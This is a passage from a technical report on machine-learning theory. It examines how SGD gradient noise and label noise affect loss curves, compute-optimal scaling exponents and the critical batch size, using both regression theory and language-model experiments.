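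Velikanov and colleagues call the two cases signal-dominated and noise-dominated phases and place the boundary at the same value of s. Paquette and colleagues find the same boundary for random mixtures of features. The change to the noise-dominated rate can come very late. In the example with q = s = 2, the two rates cross at t = (B/η)², leaving out constants. For η = 0.1 and B = 100, they cross after a million units of intrinsic time, when the excess loss is about 10⁻¹². With batches of one example, they cross after 100 units, at an excess loss of about 10⁻⁴. Paquette and colleagues warn that small simulations may end before the noise dominates.

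Wang, Liu and Chen construct an extreme case in which the features have variances λⱼ = j^(−0.8) and the squared target coefficients fall exponentially, as e^(−j). Almost the whole target is in the first few features, which gradient descent learns quickly, so its loss falls roughly as exp(−t^0.56), faster than any power of t. But minibatch noise affects all 524,288 features, including the slow ones that have almost nothing to do with the target. In their simulations, the SGD loss, averaged over 20 runs, first followed the fast decay and then changed to t^(−3/4), which has the kernel's exponent for q = 0.8. This power law comes entirely from noise, but someone who saw only the later part of the curve might conclude that the target was hard to learn.

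### Integrable and long memory

This construction has q below 1, outside the range in which Li and colleagues derived their law. Wang, Liu and Chen distinguish two kinds of memory by whether the kernel has a finite integral. With q above 1, the kernel falls faster than 1/a, and its integral stays finite however long training lasts. This is integrable memory, and it gives the constant noise term. With q between ½ and 1, the kernel falls more slowly than 1/a, and the integral keeps growing. This is long memory. (Below ½, the kernel depends on the width of the model at all times, so it has no decay law of its own.)

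Under long memory and constant η/B, label noise accumulates faster than training removes it. For q = 0.8, the noise term grows as t^(1/4) until t reaches about N^q, when the model has no slower features left. The term then levels off at a floor that scales with the total feature variance, which grows as N^0.2, so making the model ten times wider raises the floor by roughly 60%. In an infinitely wide model the total variance is infinite, so no constant η/B is stable, and B/η must grow during training to keep the loss stable.

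Language models seem to lie near the boundary. Wang, Liu and Chen fitted a version of the Volterra equation to the loss curves of language models trained with plain SGD, and found kernel exponents of 1.017, 0.952 and 0.995 for three collections of text. These correspond to values of q between 0.95 and 1.02, close to the 0.95 implied by the refitted Chinchilla exponents. If the exponent is exactly 1, the integral grows with the logarithm of t. At constant η/B, every tenfold increase in intrinsic time would then add about the same amount to the noise term, until the model's width stopped the growth. The constant third term in the law of Li and colleagues may therefore be only an approximation for language models, one that underestimates the noise in long runs.

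### Do real networks follow gradient descent plus noise?

In the regression model, noise can only raise the average loss, because the kernel and the injected noise are never negative. Neural networks have many different minima, so noise could in principle lead SGD to a better one. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this happens when the data are fresh. It contrasted a "golden path", where SGD follows the route of gradient descent with some added noise, with a "fork in the road", where small and large batches lead to different kinds of solution.

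They trained an image classifier on a synthetic set of 5 million images, another on ImageNet, and GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on web text. They compared the loss after equal numbers of steps, so the larger batches also used more data. With fresh data, larger batches consistently gave a lower loss. (For ImageNet they only imitated fresh data, by limiting training to ten passes with randomly altered images.)

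A second experiment tested whether the extra loss can be removed. Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences for 2,880 steps, then switched to batches of 512 without changing the learning rate. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 throughout, shifted later in training. For the image classifier, the curves matched without a shift. Switching from large batches to small ones raised the loss immediately. These results agree with the Volterra equation, in which a larger batch adds less new noise while the old noise fades.

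The shift in the GPT-2 curve suggests that noise had also reduced the model's progress. This does not happen in the regression model, because the average weights follow gradient descent exactly. The optimizer may be the reason, since GPT-2-small was trained with Adam, whose rescaling shortens the steps towards the optimum when noise makes the gradients larger. The image classifier was trained with SGD and momentum, which does not rescale the steps in this way.

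Two models with the same loss can make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to each answer. Before the switch to large batches, a small-batch model and a large-batch model with the same loss differed more than two large-batch models did. After the switch, this extra difference almost disappeared. It would have remained if small-batch training had set the model on a different path.

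Wang, Liu and Chen trained 300-million-parameter language models using plain SGD, with different combinations of η and B that gave the same ratio at each intrinsic time. The loss curves differed when plotted against steps but nearly coincided when plotted against intrinsic time, as the equation predicts. Li and colleagues fitted their form of the law to language models of 400 million and 1 billion parameters under one learning-rate schedule, and the fitted law accurately predicted the loss curves under two others. These fits have several free parameters, so they support the shape of the law more than the mechanism behind it.

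*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) examines networks that learn their own features but have no nonlinear units. SGD noise changed how fast the networks learned each component, but apparently not the general course of training. Without label noise, the random motion along a component disappeared once the network had learned that component.

*Through the River* (2025) compares the loss landscape of language models to a river valley. The river part of the loss measures progress along the flat valley bottom, and the hill part measures how far the weights are from the bottom. Lowering the learning rate brings the weights back down to the bottom. The regression model has the same structure, since late in training most of the remaining signal is in flat directions and most of the noise floor is in steep ones.

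The best evidence against a simple sum of signal and noise is that noise can change the loss landscape itself. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained language models of 93 and 170 million parameters and measured how quickly the loss rose around the current weights. Late in training, batches of about 0.5 million tokens led to wider basins than batches of 7.8 million. Their theory explains this as a trade-off between depth and flatness, with more noise leading to flatter but shallower minima. The curvatures λⱼ, which the Volterra equation treats as fixed, therefore depend partly on η/B. The largest curvatures also start high and fall steeply early in training, so the equation should work better after this phase. Li and colleagues fitted only the part of each curve after warmup, the initial period in which the learning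 rate rises. The wider basins are compatible with the finding that noise raises the loss in one-pass training, because a wider basin does not imply a lower loss.

### Why noise can help when data repeat

Experiments with repeated data seem to contradict this finding. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* reports training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 steps at several batch sizes, with the learning rate tuned for each. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.5% with batches of 256 to 94.9% with batches of 2,048, then fell to 92.5% with batches of 16,384. Yet the training loss was lower with batches of 16,384 (0.019) than with batches of 2,048 (0.058).

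At a fixed number of steps, a larger batch also means more passes over the data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the run with batches of 2,048 used each one about 400 times, and the run with batches of 16,384 about 3,200 times. The extra passes alone could have caused overfitting, but shorter runs with the larger batch did no better. The benefit of noise came mainly from early training. As training runs grew longer than 400 passes, the best initial learning rate for test accuracy stayed the same, while the best final learning rate kept falling.

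The two sets of results are consistent because they concern different losses. One-pass SGD directly minimizes the loss on new data, so gradient noise that hinders this minimization raises that loss. With repeated data, SGD minimizes the loss on a fixed set of examples. It can lower that loss by memorizing accidental features of those examples, including their label noise, so gradient noise that keeps SGD away from such solutions can improve performance on new data. In both settings, less gradient noise usually lowers the loss that SGD is minimizing.

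Vyas and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this explanation, because they trained the same networks on both fresh and repeated data. The repeated-data runs used small subsets, such as 50,000 of the 5 million synthetic images and about 100 million tokens of the web text. At first these runs followed the fresh-data curves, and larger batches did better. Noise became an advantage only after the runs departed from those curves and levelled off, and the small-batch runs ended with a lower loss on new data than the large-batch runs.

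Vyas and colleagues found experimentally that noise harms one-pass training for the networks and data they tested. Noise could still help in other cases, even though one-pass training has no fixed training set to memorize. They point out that weight decay, a standard method for preventing overfitting that pulls the weights towards zero, can improve one-pass training too, and they mention simple artificial problems in which noise helps SGD escape a poor minimum.

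## What the noise term does to the compute-optimal model size and data

At a constant learning rate, the excess loss is the sum of a size term, a signal term and a noise term. Li and colleagues work out which model size and per-sample learning rate minimize this sum under a fixed compute budget. Comparing their result with the best choice for exact gradient descent shows how much more compute training needs because of the noise.

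### The best split at a constant learning rate

Intrinsic time ηK equals (η/B)D, so the constant-rate law can be written as

X ≍ N^(−sq) + ((η/B)D)^(−s) + σ²η/B.

First take D as given and choose η/B. The signal term falls as η/B rises, and the noise term grows. Up to a constant factor, the loss is lowest where the two are equal, at η/B ∝ D^(−s/(1+s)). Both terms then fall as D^(−s/(1+s)), and the law becomes

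X ≍ N^(−sq) + D^(−s/(1+s)).

This has the same form as the Chinchilla law. Tuning η/B merges the noise term into the data term and lowers the data exponent from s to s/(1+s). A fit to such runs would show the loss falling more slowly with data, with no separate noise term.

The second step is to choose N with ND = C. Setting the two remaining terms equal gives D ∝ N^((s+1)q), and therefore

- N ∝ C^(1/(1+(s+1)q))
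- D ∝ C^((s+1)q/(1+(s+1)q))
- X ∝ C^(−sq/(1+q+sq)).

Without the noise term there is no reason to lower η/B as the budget grows, so it stays near the stability limit and the signal term falls as D^(−s). The balance is then D ∝ N^q, which gives

- N ∝ C^(1/(1+q))
- D ∝ C^(q/(1+q))
- X ∝ C^(−sq/(1+q)).

The table compares the two results for s = 0.4 and q = 2.

| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
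| Loss exponent | 0.267 | 0.211 |
| Data exponent | 0.667 | 0.737 |
| Model-size exponent | 0.333 | 0.263 |
| With 1,000 times the compute: model size | × 10 | × 6.2 |
| With 1,000 times the compute: data | × 100 | × 162 |
| With 1,000 times the compute: excess loss | ÷ 6.3 | ÷ 4.3 |
| With 1,000 times the compute: η/B | unchanged | ÷ 4.3 |

Noise moves compute towards data because a larger model does not reduce the noise, so all of the extra compute goes into data. To halve the excess loss, the model needs 2.4 times as many parameters, which halves the size term, and 5.7 times the intrinsic time, which halves the signal term. Without noise, this takes 5.7 times the data and 13.5 times the compute. With noise, η/B also has to halve. Each example then contributes half as much intrinsic time, so training needs 11.3 times the data and 27 times the compute. In general, reducing the excess loss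 by a factor of k multiplies the data by an extra factor of k, compared with gradient descent.

Noise still contributes substantially to the excess loss of the compute-optimal run. If we treat the law as an exact sum, the size, signal and noise terms at the optimum are in the ratio 1/q : 1 : s, whatever the constants in front of them. For s = 0.4 and q = 2, noise makes up 21% of the excess loss at every compute budget. Lowering η/B further would reduce the noise term but raise the signal term by more.

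Noise lowers the loss exponent more on easier tasks. With q = 2 and s = 1, the exponent falls from 0.667 to 0.4. Gradient descent learns such tasks so quickly that reducing the noise takes up a larger part of the compute budget.

For a given target, the product sq is constant, so the loss exponent is larger when the feature variances fall more slowly. With sq = 0.8, lowering q from 2 to 1.2 raises the exponent from 0.211 to 0.267. Li and colleagues think this explains why large language models use compute more efficiently than small ones. The connection to model size is loose, because q describes how fast the feature variances fall, not how many features the model has.

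### Four phases without label noise

Paquette and colleagues study the same question with σ² = 0 and a learning rate that does not depend on the budget. Their model uses random mixtures of the features. In one of their examples, with a budget of 10 million operations, the best model size is about 6,400 parameters. A model with 1,600 parameters can train on about 6,000 examples but is too small to reach a low loss, while a model with 51,200 parameters can train on only about 200 examples and hardly learns.

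When q is above 1, their loss has four terms:

X ≍ t^(−s) + N^(−q·min(s,1)) + t^(−(1−1/q))/N + (η/B)t^(−(2−1/q)).

The four terms are the signal term, the size term, a distortion term and the noise term. The distortion term comes from the random mixing, which spreads a little of the most important features over all the model's directions. The part in flat directions takes a long time to learn. The distortion term appears only if s is also above 1.

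At the compute optimum, two of the terms are equal and the others are smaller. The values of q and s determine which two, and this divides the possible tasks into four phases, some with subphases. The table lists the main cases in this report's notation.

| Phase | Capacity exponent | Source exponent | Terms that balance | Model size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | q > 1 | s < 1 | Signal and size | C^(1/(1+q)) | C^(−sq/(1+q)) |
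| Ib | q < 1 | s < 1 | Signal and size | C^(1/2) | C^(−sq/2) |
| II | q > 1 | 1 < s < 2 − 1/q | Signal and distortion | C^(1−q/(1+sq)) | C^(−sq/(1+sq)) |
| III | q > 1 | s > 2 − 1/q | Noise and distortion | C^(1/2) | C^(−(1−1/(2q))) |
| IVa | 0.59 < q < 1 | s > 1 | Noise and size | C^(1/2) | C^(−q/2) |

In Phase I, the number of parameters limits the loss. It is best to train each model until it has almost reached its lowest possible loss, and to use any further compute on a larger model. Phase Ia has the same exponents as the noise-free calculation above. In Phase II, distortion slows training before the model reaches its lowest possible loss. Paquette and colleagues find that training through this slow period is never optimal, because a larger model always reaches a lower loss with the same compute.

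Optimizer noise matters only in Phases III and IV. Phase III contains the very easy tasks, with s above 2 − 1/q, for which noise from early in training fades more slowly than the signal term. This noise keeps the loss higher, so training has to last longer before distortion dominates. With q = s = 2, the noise lowers the loss exponent from 0.8 to 0.75 and raises the data exponent from 0.4 to 0.5, so here too it shifts compute towards data.

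When q is below 1, the total feature variance grows with model size, and a stable learning rate has to shrink as N^(q−1). This also shrinks the noise. If s is below 1, the noise remains smaller than the signal term until the model reaches its limit, and the task belongs to Phase I. If s is above 1, the signal fades first and noise controls the last part of training, which is Phase IV. (Below q = ½, noise becomes irrelevant again, in a subphase called Ic.)

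### Why model size often grows as the square root of compute

In Phases Ib, III and IVa, the best model size is proportional to C^(1/2) regardless of q and s, so the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Paquette and colleagues suggest that a universal scaling law may explain this, and connect it with Chinchilla, for which Hoffmann and colleagues found roughly the same scaling.

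The square root arises for two different reasons in their formulas. In Phase III, the noise term equals the distortion term multiplied by (η/B)N/t. When the two terms are set equal, their shared powers of t cancel, leaving t = (η/B)N. Since η/B is constant, t is proportional to N, and so is D.

In Phases Ib and IVa, the square root comes from the stability limit, and in Phase Ib it does not depend on noise. Training has to continue until intrinsic time t ≈ N^q, when the model learns its slowest feature. Each example can contribute only about N^(q−1) of intrinsic time, so the number of examples needed is D ∝ N^q / N^(q−1) = N.

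Phase IVb, where q lies between 0.5 and about 0.59, is an exception. The noise there is so strong that the optimal model size grows faster than the square root of compute. A larger model needs a lower learning rate to stay stable, and the lower rate reduces the noise. Paquette and colleagues show that if the learning rate is tuned, Phases IVa and IVb merge into one, with a model-size exponent slightly above ½.

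In Phases I to III, the largest stable learning rate is best, even where noise limits the loss. A higher rate injects more noise but also makes early noise decay sooner, and for q above 1 the second effect is stronger. With label noise, the largest stable rate is no longer best, because training keeps injecting noise until the end.

### How well simulations match the exponents

Paquette and colleagues tested the predictions on models with 200 to 12,800 parameters, at a point on the boundary between Phases II and III. The solution of the Volterra equation matched the training curves. They estimated the exponents with the methods Hoffmann and colleagues used for language models. The measured loss exponent was 0.648, compared with a predicted 0.643. For model size, two methods gave exponents of 0.508 and 0.525, compared with a predicted 0.5.

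The agreement is good, but it can't show that noise controls the optimum, because the signal and noise terms fall at the same rate on the boundary and the formulas for Phases II and III therefore give the same exponents. (The predicted 0.643 corresponds to q = 1.4 and s ≈ 1.29.) Tests away from the boundary are more informative about the role of noise, but the match there is less exact. At q = 1.4 and s = 2, well inside Phase III, the measured exponents followed the four-term formula for models of finite size but had not yet reached their limiting values. In Phase IV, quantitative agreement would have required larger models than the team could simulate.

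The exponents had not reached their final values even after a day of computing on one A100 GPU. Paquette and colleagues warn that exponents in empirical scaling laws may also still be changing when measured over a limited range. About 1,000 parameters are enough in every phase if an error of 0.05 is acceptable.

Label noise appears only in a footnote. With label noise, the same laws hold until it becomes the limiting factor, after which neither more compute nor a larger model helps. The constant-rate law gives a rough estimate of when this happens. If q = 2, s = 0.4, σ² = 0.001 and η/B is about 1, then, ignoring constants, the label noise becomes as large as the signal after about 30 million examples, in a model of about 5,600 features. Beyond that point, the loss can fall only if η/B falls too.

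### Learning-rate decay and the missing variance term

Lin and colleagues include label noise but lower the learning rate during training. They use batches of one example and halve the rate at regular intervals, about log D times in all. For s below 1, and with D′ = D/log D and η as the initial rate, their result is

X ≍ N^(−sq) + (ηD′)^(−s) + min(N, (ηD′)^(1/q))/D′,

for σ² = 1. The last term is the variance, which corresponds to the noise term here. Its numerator is the number of features that the model has learned, so each learned feature adds about 1/D′ to the loss, much as each fitted coefficient does in ordinary regression.

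This is far less noise than a constant rate leaves. For example, with q = 2, s = 0.4, η = 0.1 and D′ = 1 million, the model has learned about 316 features, so the variance is about 0.0003 and the signal term is about 0.01. At a constant rate of 0.1, the noise term σ²η/B would be 0.1 and would make up most of the excess loss.

How the variance compares with the signal term depends on the task:

- If s is below 1 − 1/q, the variance falls faster than the signal term. The best allocation is then the noise-free one, up to logarithms.
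- If s equals 1 − 1/q, as in their main theorem, the variance in a large model is about η times the signal term. Lin and colleagues describe it as strictly smaller in order. But with η constant, their formulas make the two fall at the same rate, so the variance changes the constant and leaves the exponent alone.
- If s is between 1 − 1/q and 1, the variance would eventually exceed the signal term at a constant initial rate. The initial rate therefore has to fall as the budget grows.

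In the last case, the variance still slows the fall in loss after tuning. The best loss falls as C^(−sq/(2+sq)), compared with C^(−sq/(1+q)) without noise. With q = 2 and s = 0.8, the exponent's magnitude drops from 0.533 to 0.444. Lin and colleagues nevertheless take this as another instance of the variance dropping out, because the tuned loss again has only a size term and a data term.

Their simulations fit the predictions well. For q = 2 and s = ½, the fitted exponents were 1.07 for model size and 0.49 for data, compared with the predicted 1.0 and 0.5. They also conjecture that small variance explains the simple scaling laws of language models, and note that these laws broke down when another team trained on the same text up to seven times. This is weak support for the conjecture, since repeated text also contains less new information.

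In March 2026, *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* described Phase Ia as the only phase solved for SGD with label noise. Wang, Liu and Chen have since derived the best compute exponents for the other phases, with schedules that vary the learning rate and batch size together.

### Networks that learn their features

*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* returns to constant learning rates without label noise, but lets the model change its features. The model is a linear network with two layers, and a separate parameter sets how fast the first layer learns. If that layer does not learn at all, the results match Phases Ia, II and III, which the paper calls hard, easy and super-easy tasks. (The paper has a different size term for some easy tasks, but training at the compute optimum stops before that term matters.)

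For hard tasks, feature learning raises the loss exponent from sq/(1+q) to 2sq/(2+q(1+s)). With s = 0.4 and q = 2, it rises from 0.267 to 0.333. At the same values, the data exponent falls from 0.667 to 0.583, because the network needs fewer examples to reach the loss limit set by its size. Feature learning has the opposite effect to noise on both the loss and the allocation. It does not change the exponents for tasks with s above 1.

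Noise changes the exponents only for super-easy tasks. Feature learning speeds up the decay of the signal and the noise by the same factor, so on hard tasks the noise still fades faster than the signal. In simulations of a super-easy task, the loss first fell as it does under gradient descent, then at the slower rate of the noise term, and finally at the still slower rate of the distortion term.

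The paper suggests that this explains why SGD noise seems to have little effect in one-pass training of real networks, since most real tasks appear to have s below 1. Its experiments support the theory of feature learning. Depth-4 networks that learned functions on a circle and networks trained on a million synthetic handwritten digits both followed the predicted exponents. On 5 million synthetic photographs, the loss eventually fell faster than predicted. But these experiments mainly test the signal term, and the argument about noise assumes there is no label noise. Text is always partly unpredictable, so a constant η/B would leave a noise floor however hard the task was.

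### Which assumptions account for the differences

The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. The next table gives the loss exponent for q = 2 and two values of s, leaving out logarithms.

| Assumptions | s = 0.4 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient descent | 0.267 | 0.533 |
| No label noise, constant η/B | 0.267 | 0.533 |
| Label noise, same η/B at every budget | 0 | 0 |
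| Label noise, constant η/B tuned to the budget | 0.211 | 0.348 |
| Label noise, decaying learning rate with tuned start | 0.267 | 0.444 |
| No label noise, constant η/B, feature learning | 0.333 | 0.571 |

Label noise makes the largest difference. Without it, minibatch noise affects the exponent only if s exceeds 2 − 1/q (1.5 here). With label noise and a constant learning rate, minibatch noise affects the exponent for every task. Learning-rate decay removes this effect for tasks with s below 1 − 1/q (0.5 here), but only reduces it for easier tasks. Whether minibatch noise matters for a given task can therefore differ between theories.

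For language models, the measured kernel exponents give a q close to 1. The threshold 1 − 1/q is then close to zero, so almost any task is easy enough for label noise to matter even when the learning rate decays. At q = 1, the constant-rate and decaying-rate formulas both give a data exponent of s/(1+s) and a size exponent of s. With the refitted Chinchilla size exponent of 0.348, the data exponent should be about 0.26, and model size should grow as C^0.43. The refitted data exponent is 0.366, which implies that model size grows as C^0.51.

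Wang, Liu and Chen note that at q ≈ 1, the four-phase theory predicts an optimal model size that grows roughly as the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues found. The noise-free calculation gives the same square root at q = 1, so this agreement is not evidence that noise affected the Chinchilla results. If anything, the refitted exponents resemble those expected when noise contributes little to the loss. The compute budgets may have been too small for label noise to become the limiting factor, or feature learning may have changed the exponents in ways the fixed-feature formulas do not capture.

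## How large a batch can be before it wastes data

Under a fixed data budget, a larger batch can shorten training without raising the loss, up to the critical batch size. Beyond that size, reaching the same loss takes noticeably more data. For plain SGD, this limit follows from the constant-rate law and the largest stable learning rate.

### The critical batch size of plain SGD

In a wide model, the law for the excess loss is

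X ≍ ((η/B)D)^(−s) + σ²η/B.

Once D is fixed, the learning rate and batch size matter only through their ratio, whose best value is about D^(−s/(1+s)). By the linear scaling rule, a batch of any size can have this ratio and reach the same loss, as long as η stays below its stability limit of about 1. The largest batch that can still have the best ratio is therefore

B = D^(s/(s+1)).

Wang and colleagues derive this as the critical batch size of SGD and show that momentum can raise it. For s = 0.5 and a billion training examples, ignoring constant factors, the critical batch size is 1,000 examples, and the run takes a million steps. The table shows the effect of smaller and larger batches when σ² = 1.

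| Batch size | Steps | Best learning rate | Signal term | Noise term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.0032 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.000001 |

For batches above 1,000 examples, the noise soon becomes negligible, but the run has too few steps to learn the signal. The excess loss is then about K^(−s). If the batch grows with the data as B = D^b, this equals D^(−s(1−b)). In the last row B = D^(2/3), so the loss exponent is 1/6, half the 1/3 for small batches. Reducing the excess loss tenfold would then take a million times as much data, compared with a thousand times as much for small batches.

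The critical batch size depends strongly on the task. With a billion examples, it is about 30 for s = 0.2, about 30,000 for s = 1 and a million for s = 2. On a hard task the signal fades slowly, so SGD needs a high η/B to make progress, and η reaches its limit while the batch is still small.

Wang and colleagues tested these predictions in simulated regression with s = 0.3 and q = 4. With 16,384 examples and tuned learning rates, the loss was nearly flat for small batches and then rose. When they increased the batch size as D^0.4 and as D^0.8, the loss fell with D, with exponents close to the predicted 0.18 and 0.06. They also trained an image classifier on ImageNet, where SGD's best loss again got worse at large batch sizes, but they did not measure an exponent.

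The same law also gives the data needed to reach a chosen excess loss X. With σ² = 1, small batches need about X^(−(1+s)/s) examples, whatever the batch size B. For large batches, the number of steps stays fixed at about X^(−1/s), so the data needed grows in proportion to B. The two data requirements are equal at the critical batch size, B = 1/X, which doubles when X is halved.

### The gradient noise scale

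An older account of the critical batch size starts from a single step. McCandlish and colleagues calculate how much one step can lower the loss when the gradient is noisy. Let G be the exact gradient, H the Hessian and Σ the covariance of a single example's gradient. One step changes the expected loss by about

−η|G|² + ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first part is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the loss from overshooting, which comes partly from the curvature along the gradient and partly from the noise. Minimizing over η gives the best learning rate and the largest expected drop in loss. Both equal their noise-free values divided by 1 + B_noise/B, where

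B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

is the gradient noise scale. A batch of this size makes half as much progress per step as an exact gradient would. Well below it, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress, and well above it, doubling the batch adds almost nothing. If every direction had the same curvature, the formula would reduce to tr(Σ)/|G|², the total gradient variance divided by the squared length of the gradient. McCandlish and colleagues mostly measured this simpler version, which doesn't require the Hessian.

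A whole run then follows from simple arithmetic, if the noise scale stays constant. Suppose exact gradients would reach the target in Kmin steps. A minibatch run needs K = Kmin(1 + B_noise/B) steps. Multiplying by B gives D = Dmin(1 + B/B_noise), with Dmin = Kmin × B_noise. The two expressions combine into

(K/Kmin − 1)(D/Dmin − 1) = 1,

which is a hyperbola. In real training the noise scale changes, so McCandlish and colleagues fitted the hyperbola to completed runs and defined the critical batch size as Dmin/Kmin. It should roughly equal the average noise scale over the run.

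At the critical size, training needs twice the minimum data and twice the minimum number of steps. A batch a tenth as large needs only 10% more than the minimum data but 11 times the minimum steps. A batch ten times as large needs 11 times the minimum data and 1.1 times the minimum steps. On the hyperbola, the required data keeps falling as the batch shrinks, all the way to a batch of one. If the critical size is 1,000, a batch of one needs only 0.1% more than the minimum data.

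The hyperbola and the SGD theory agree that small batches need a nearly constant amount of data and large batches a nearly constant number of steps. The reason can be seen in a single weight with λ = σ² = 1 and an error of e. Its noise scale is 1/e² + 2, which is 3 when e = 1 and 102 when e = 0.1. Once the error is small, the noise scale is about 1/(2X), half the critical batch size that the constant-rate law gives when constants are dropped.

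This example also shows why the noise scale depends on the learning rate. When the weight has reached its noise floor, e² averages about η/(2B), so the noise scale is about 2B/η. Lowering the learning rate tenfold therefore makes the measured noise scale ten times larger. McCandlish and colleagues warn that too small a learning rate inflates the measurement, though their measurements from well-tuned runs agreed at the same loss. For an ImageNet classifier, they measured noise scales of 2,000 to 100,000 images during the main part of training, and hundreds of thousands or millions after the learning rate had dropped.

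McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge that the one-step argument uses the learning rate that lowers the loss most on the next step, which is generally not the best choice for the whole run. Steep and flat directions can also have very different noise scales.

The noise scale still predicted the critical batch size to within about an order of magnitude. The team trained image classifiers, image generators, a language model and game-playing agents at many batch sizes, tuning a constant learning rate separately for each. The critical size ranged from about 20 images for a small image autoencoder to at least millions of observations for an agent playing the video game Dota 2. For the hardest version of Dota, the team lacked the resources for the full set of runs and reported only the noise scale and the batch size in use. The noise scale typically grew tenfold or more during a run. For language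 models of several sizes, it was about the same at equal loss, so larger models reached larger noise scales only because they reached a lower loss.

### Measurements on language models

Compute-optimal training increases model size and data together, so it can't show which of them raises the critical batch size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues varied them separately in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024). They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters with Adam on web text. For each model, they trained with batches of 256 sequences on a set amount of data, recorded the loss reached, and counted how many steps other batch sizes needed to reach the same loss.

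Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after warmup and evaluated a running average of the weights, because a decay schedule requires setting the run's length in advance. They defined the critical batch size as the one at which training needs 20% more data than it would under perfect scaling from the 256-sequence run. This limit is stricter than McCandlish and colleagues', which allows the data to double.

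When data grew in proportion to model size, the critical batch size was 93.2 × N^0.47 sequences, with N in millions of parameters and 512 tokens per sequence. That is about 750 sequences for the smallest model and 2,600 for the largest. When all models had the same target data of about 3 billion tokens, the exponent dropped to 0.087, so the critical batch size rose by only about 20% from 151 million to 1.2 billion parameters. In the third set of runs, a 302-million-parameter model trained on between 0.28 and 4 times its compute-optimal amount of data, and the critical batch size grew with data about as fast as in the first set. Using longer contexts or making a model deeper instead of wider made little difference.

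The regression model gives the same answer. D^(s/(s+1)) does not depend on N, because additional features lie in flat directions, which add little noise and do not lower the stability limit. Zhang and colleagues argue similarly that, with suitable initialization and learning rates, a network's training approaches a limit as the network gets wider, so the critical batch size should eventually stop changing.

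In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) confirmed the pattern with different methods. They trained about 400 models with up to 3.3 billion parameters, using AdamW and a learning rate that fell linearly to zero. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against data and read off the data needed to reach each target loss, so they didn't have to guess the run lengths in advance. They then fitted the hyperbola to the results. The critical batch size was 0.0471 × Dmin^0.462 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

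Bergsma and colleagues compared the two laws using the hyperbola, in which a batch that needs 20% more data is one fifth of the critical size. After this correction, both laws give a critical batch size of 12 to 17 million tokens for 100 billion tokens of data. Their exponents, 0.46 and 0.47, are nearly the same even though the two teams used different text, schedules and optimizer settings. Bergsma and colleagues' exponent is less certain than this agreement suggests, because refitting with their largest runs included gave about 0.5.

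Outside evidence also gives some support to Bergsma and colleagues' law. The team that developed LAMB, an optimizer for large batches, trained the language model BERT on about 85 billion tokens and saw no speedup when it doubled the batch from 8.4 to 16.8 million tokens. The law puts the critical size for that run at about 12 million tokens.

These results differ from an earlier law in which the critical batch size depends only on the loss. Bergsma and colleagues found that such a law holds only for a fixed model size or a fixed ratio of data to parameters. The constant-rate law suggests that this is because the critical batch size depends on the part of the loss that more training could still remove. That part can differ between two models with the same total loss, because more of one model's loss may come from its limited size.

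The theory predicts the exponent less well. For a tuned constant learning rate, it predicts that the critical batch size grows with exponent s/(s+1), the same exponent with which the data term falls. That exponent is 0.28 in Bergsma and colleagues' loss fit and 0.37 in the refitted Chinchilla law, both clearly below the measured 0.46. Averaging the weights does not remove the discrepancy. For averaged SGD, Zhang and colleagues derive a critical batch size of D^(1 − q/(1+sq)) when s is between 1 − 1/q and 2, and of one for harder tasks. At q = 1, roughly the value measured for language models, this again equals D^(s/(s+1)). Both formulas are for plain SGD, but the measurements used Adam or AdamW.

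Even at the critical batch size, training on more data takes more steps. With an exponent of 0.46, ten times the data allows a batch about 2.9 times as large, so the run needs about 3.5 times as many steps.

### How flat the loss is below the limit

Bergsma and colleagues also report final losses for a 610-million-parameter model trained on 12.1 billion tokens. The table lists them for the default settings and for the best weight decay at each batch size.

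| Batch, in sequences | Batch, in tokens | Default settings | Weight decay tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.13 million | 2.595 | 2.579 |
| 126 | 0.26 million | 2.570 | 2.565 |
| 252 | 0.52 million | 2.563 | 2.563 |
| 504 | 1.0 million | 2.573 | 2.570 |
| 1,008 | 2.1 million | 2.599 | 2.592 |
| 2,016 | 4.1 million | 2.649 | 2.637 |
| 4,032 | 8.3 million | 2.755 | 2.733 |
| 8,064 | 16.5 million | 2.923 | 2.891 |

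With tuned weight decay, losses differ by only 0.007 between batches of 0.26 and 1.0 million tokens. They then rise increasingly fast.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found an even flatter curve when training a 208-million-parameter model on 10.4 billion tokens, with the learning rate tuned at each batch size. The best losses for batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens were within 0.001 of each other, and the best loss at 2 million was within 0.004 of those. The paper concludes that all four batch sizes were below the critical batch size.

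In Bergsma and colleagues' table, increasing the batch size from 0.52 to 2.1 million tokens raises the loss by 0.029, about seven times as much as in the 2026 sweep. The two experiments used the same text collection and similar amounts of data, so the optimizer is a likely cause. The 2026 sweep used MuonH, which makes each update about equally strong in all directions of a weight matrix and keeps the size of the matrix fixed. The models, context lengths and learning-rate schedules also differed, so the comparison can't show that the optimizer caused the difference. Still, a critical batch size measured with AdamW may be too low for another optimizer.

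### Published laws for the optimal batch size

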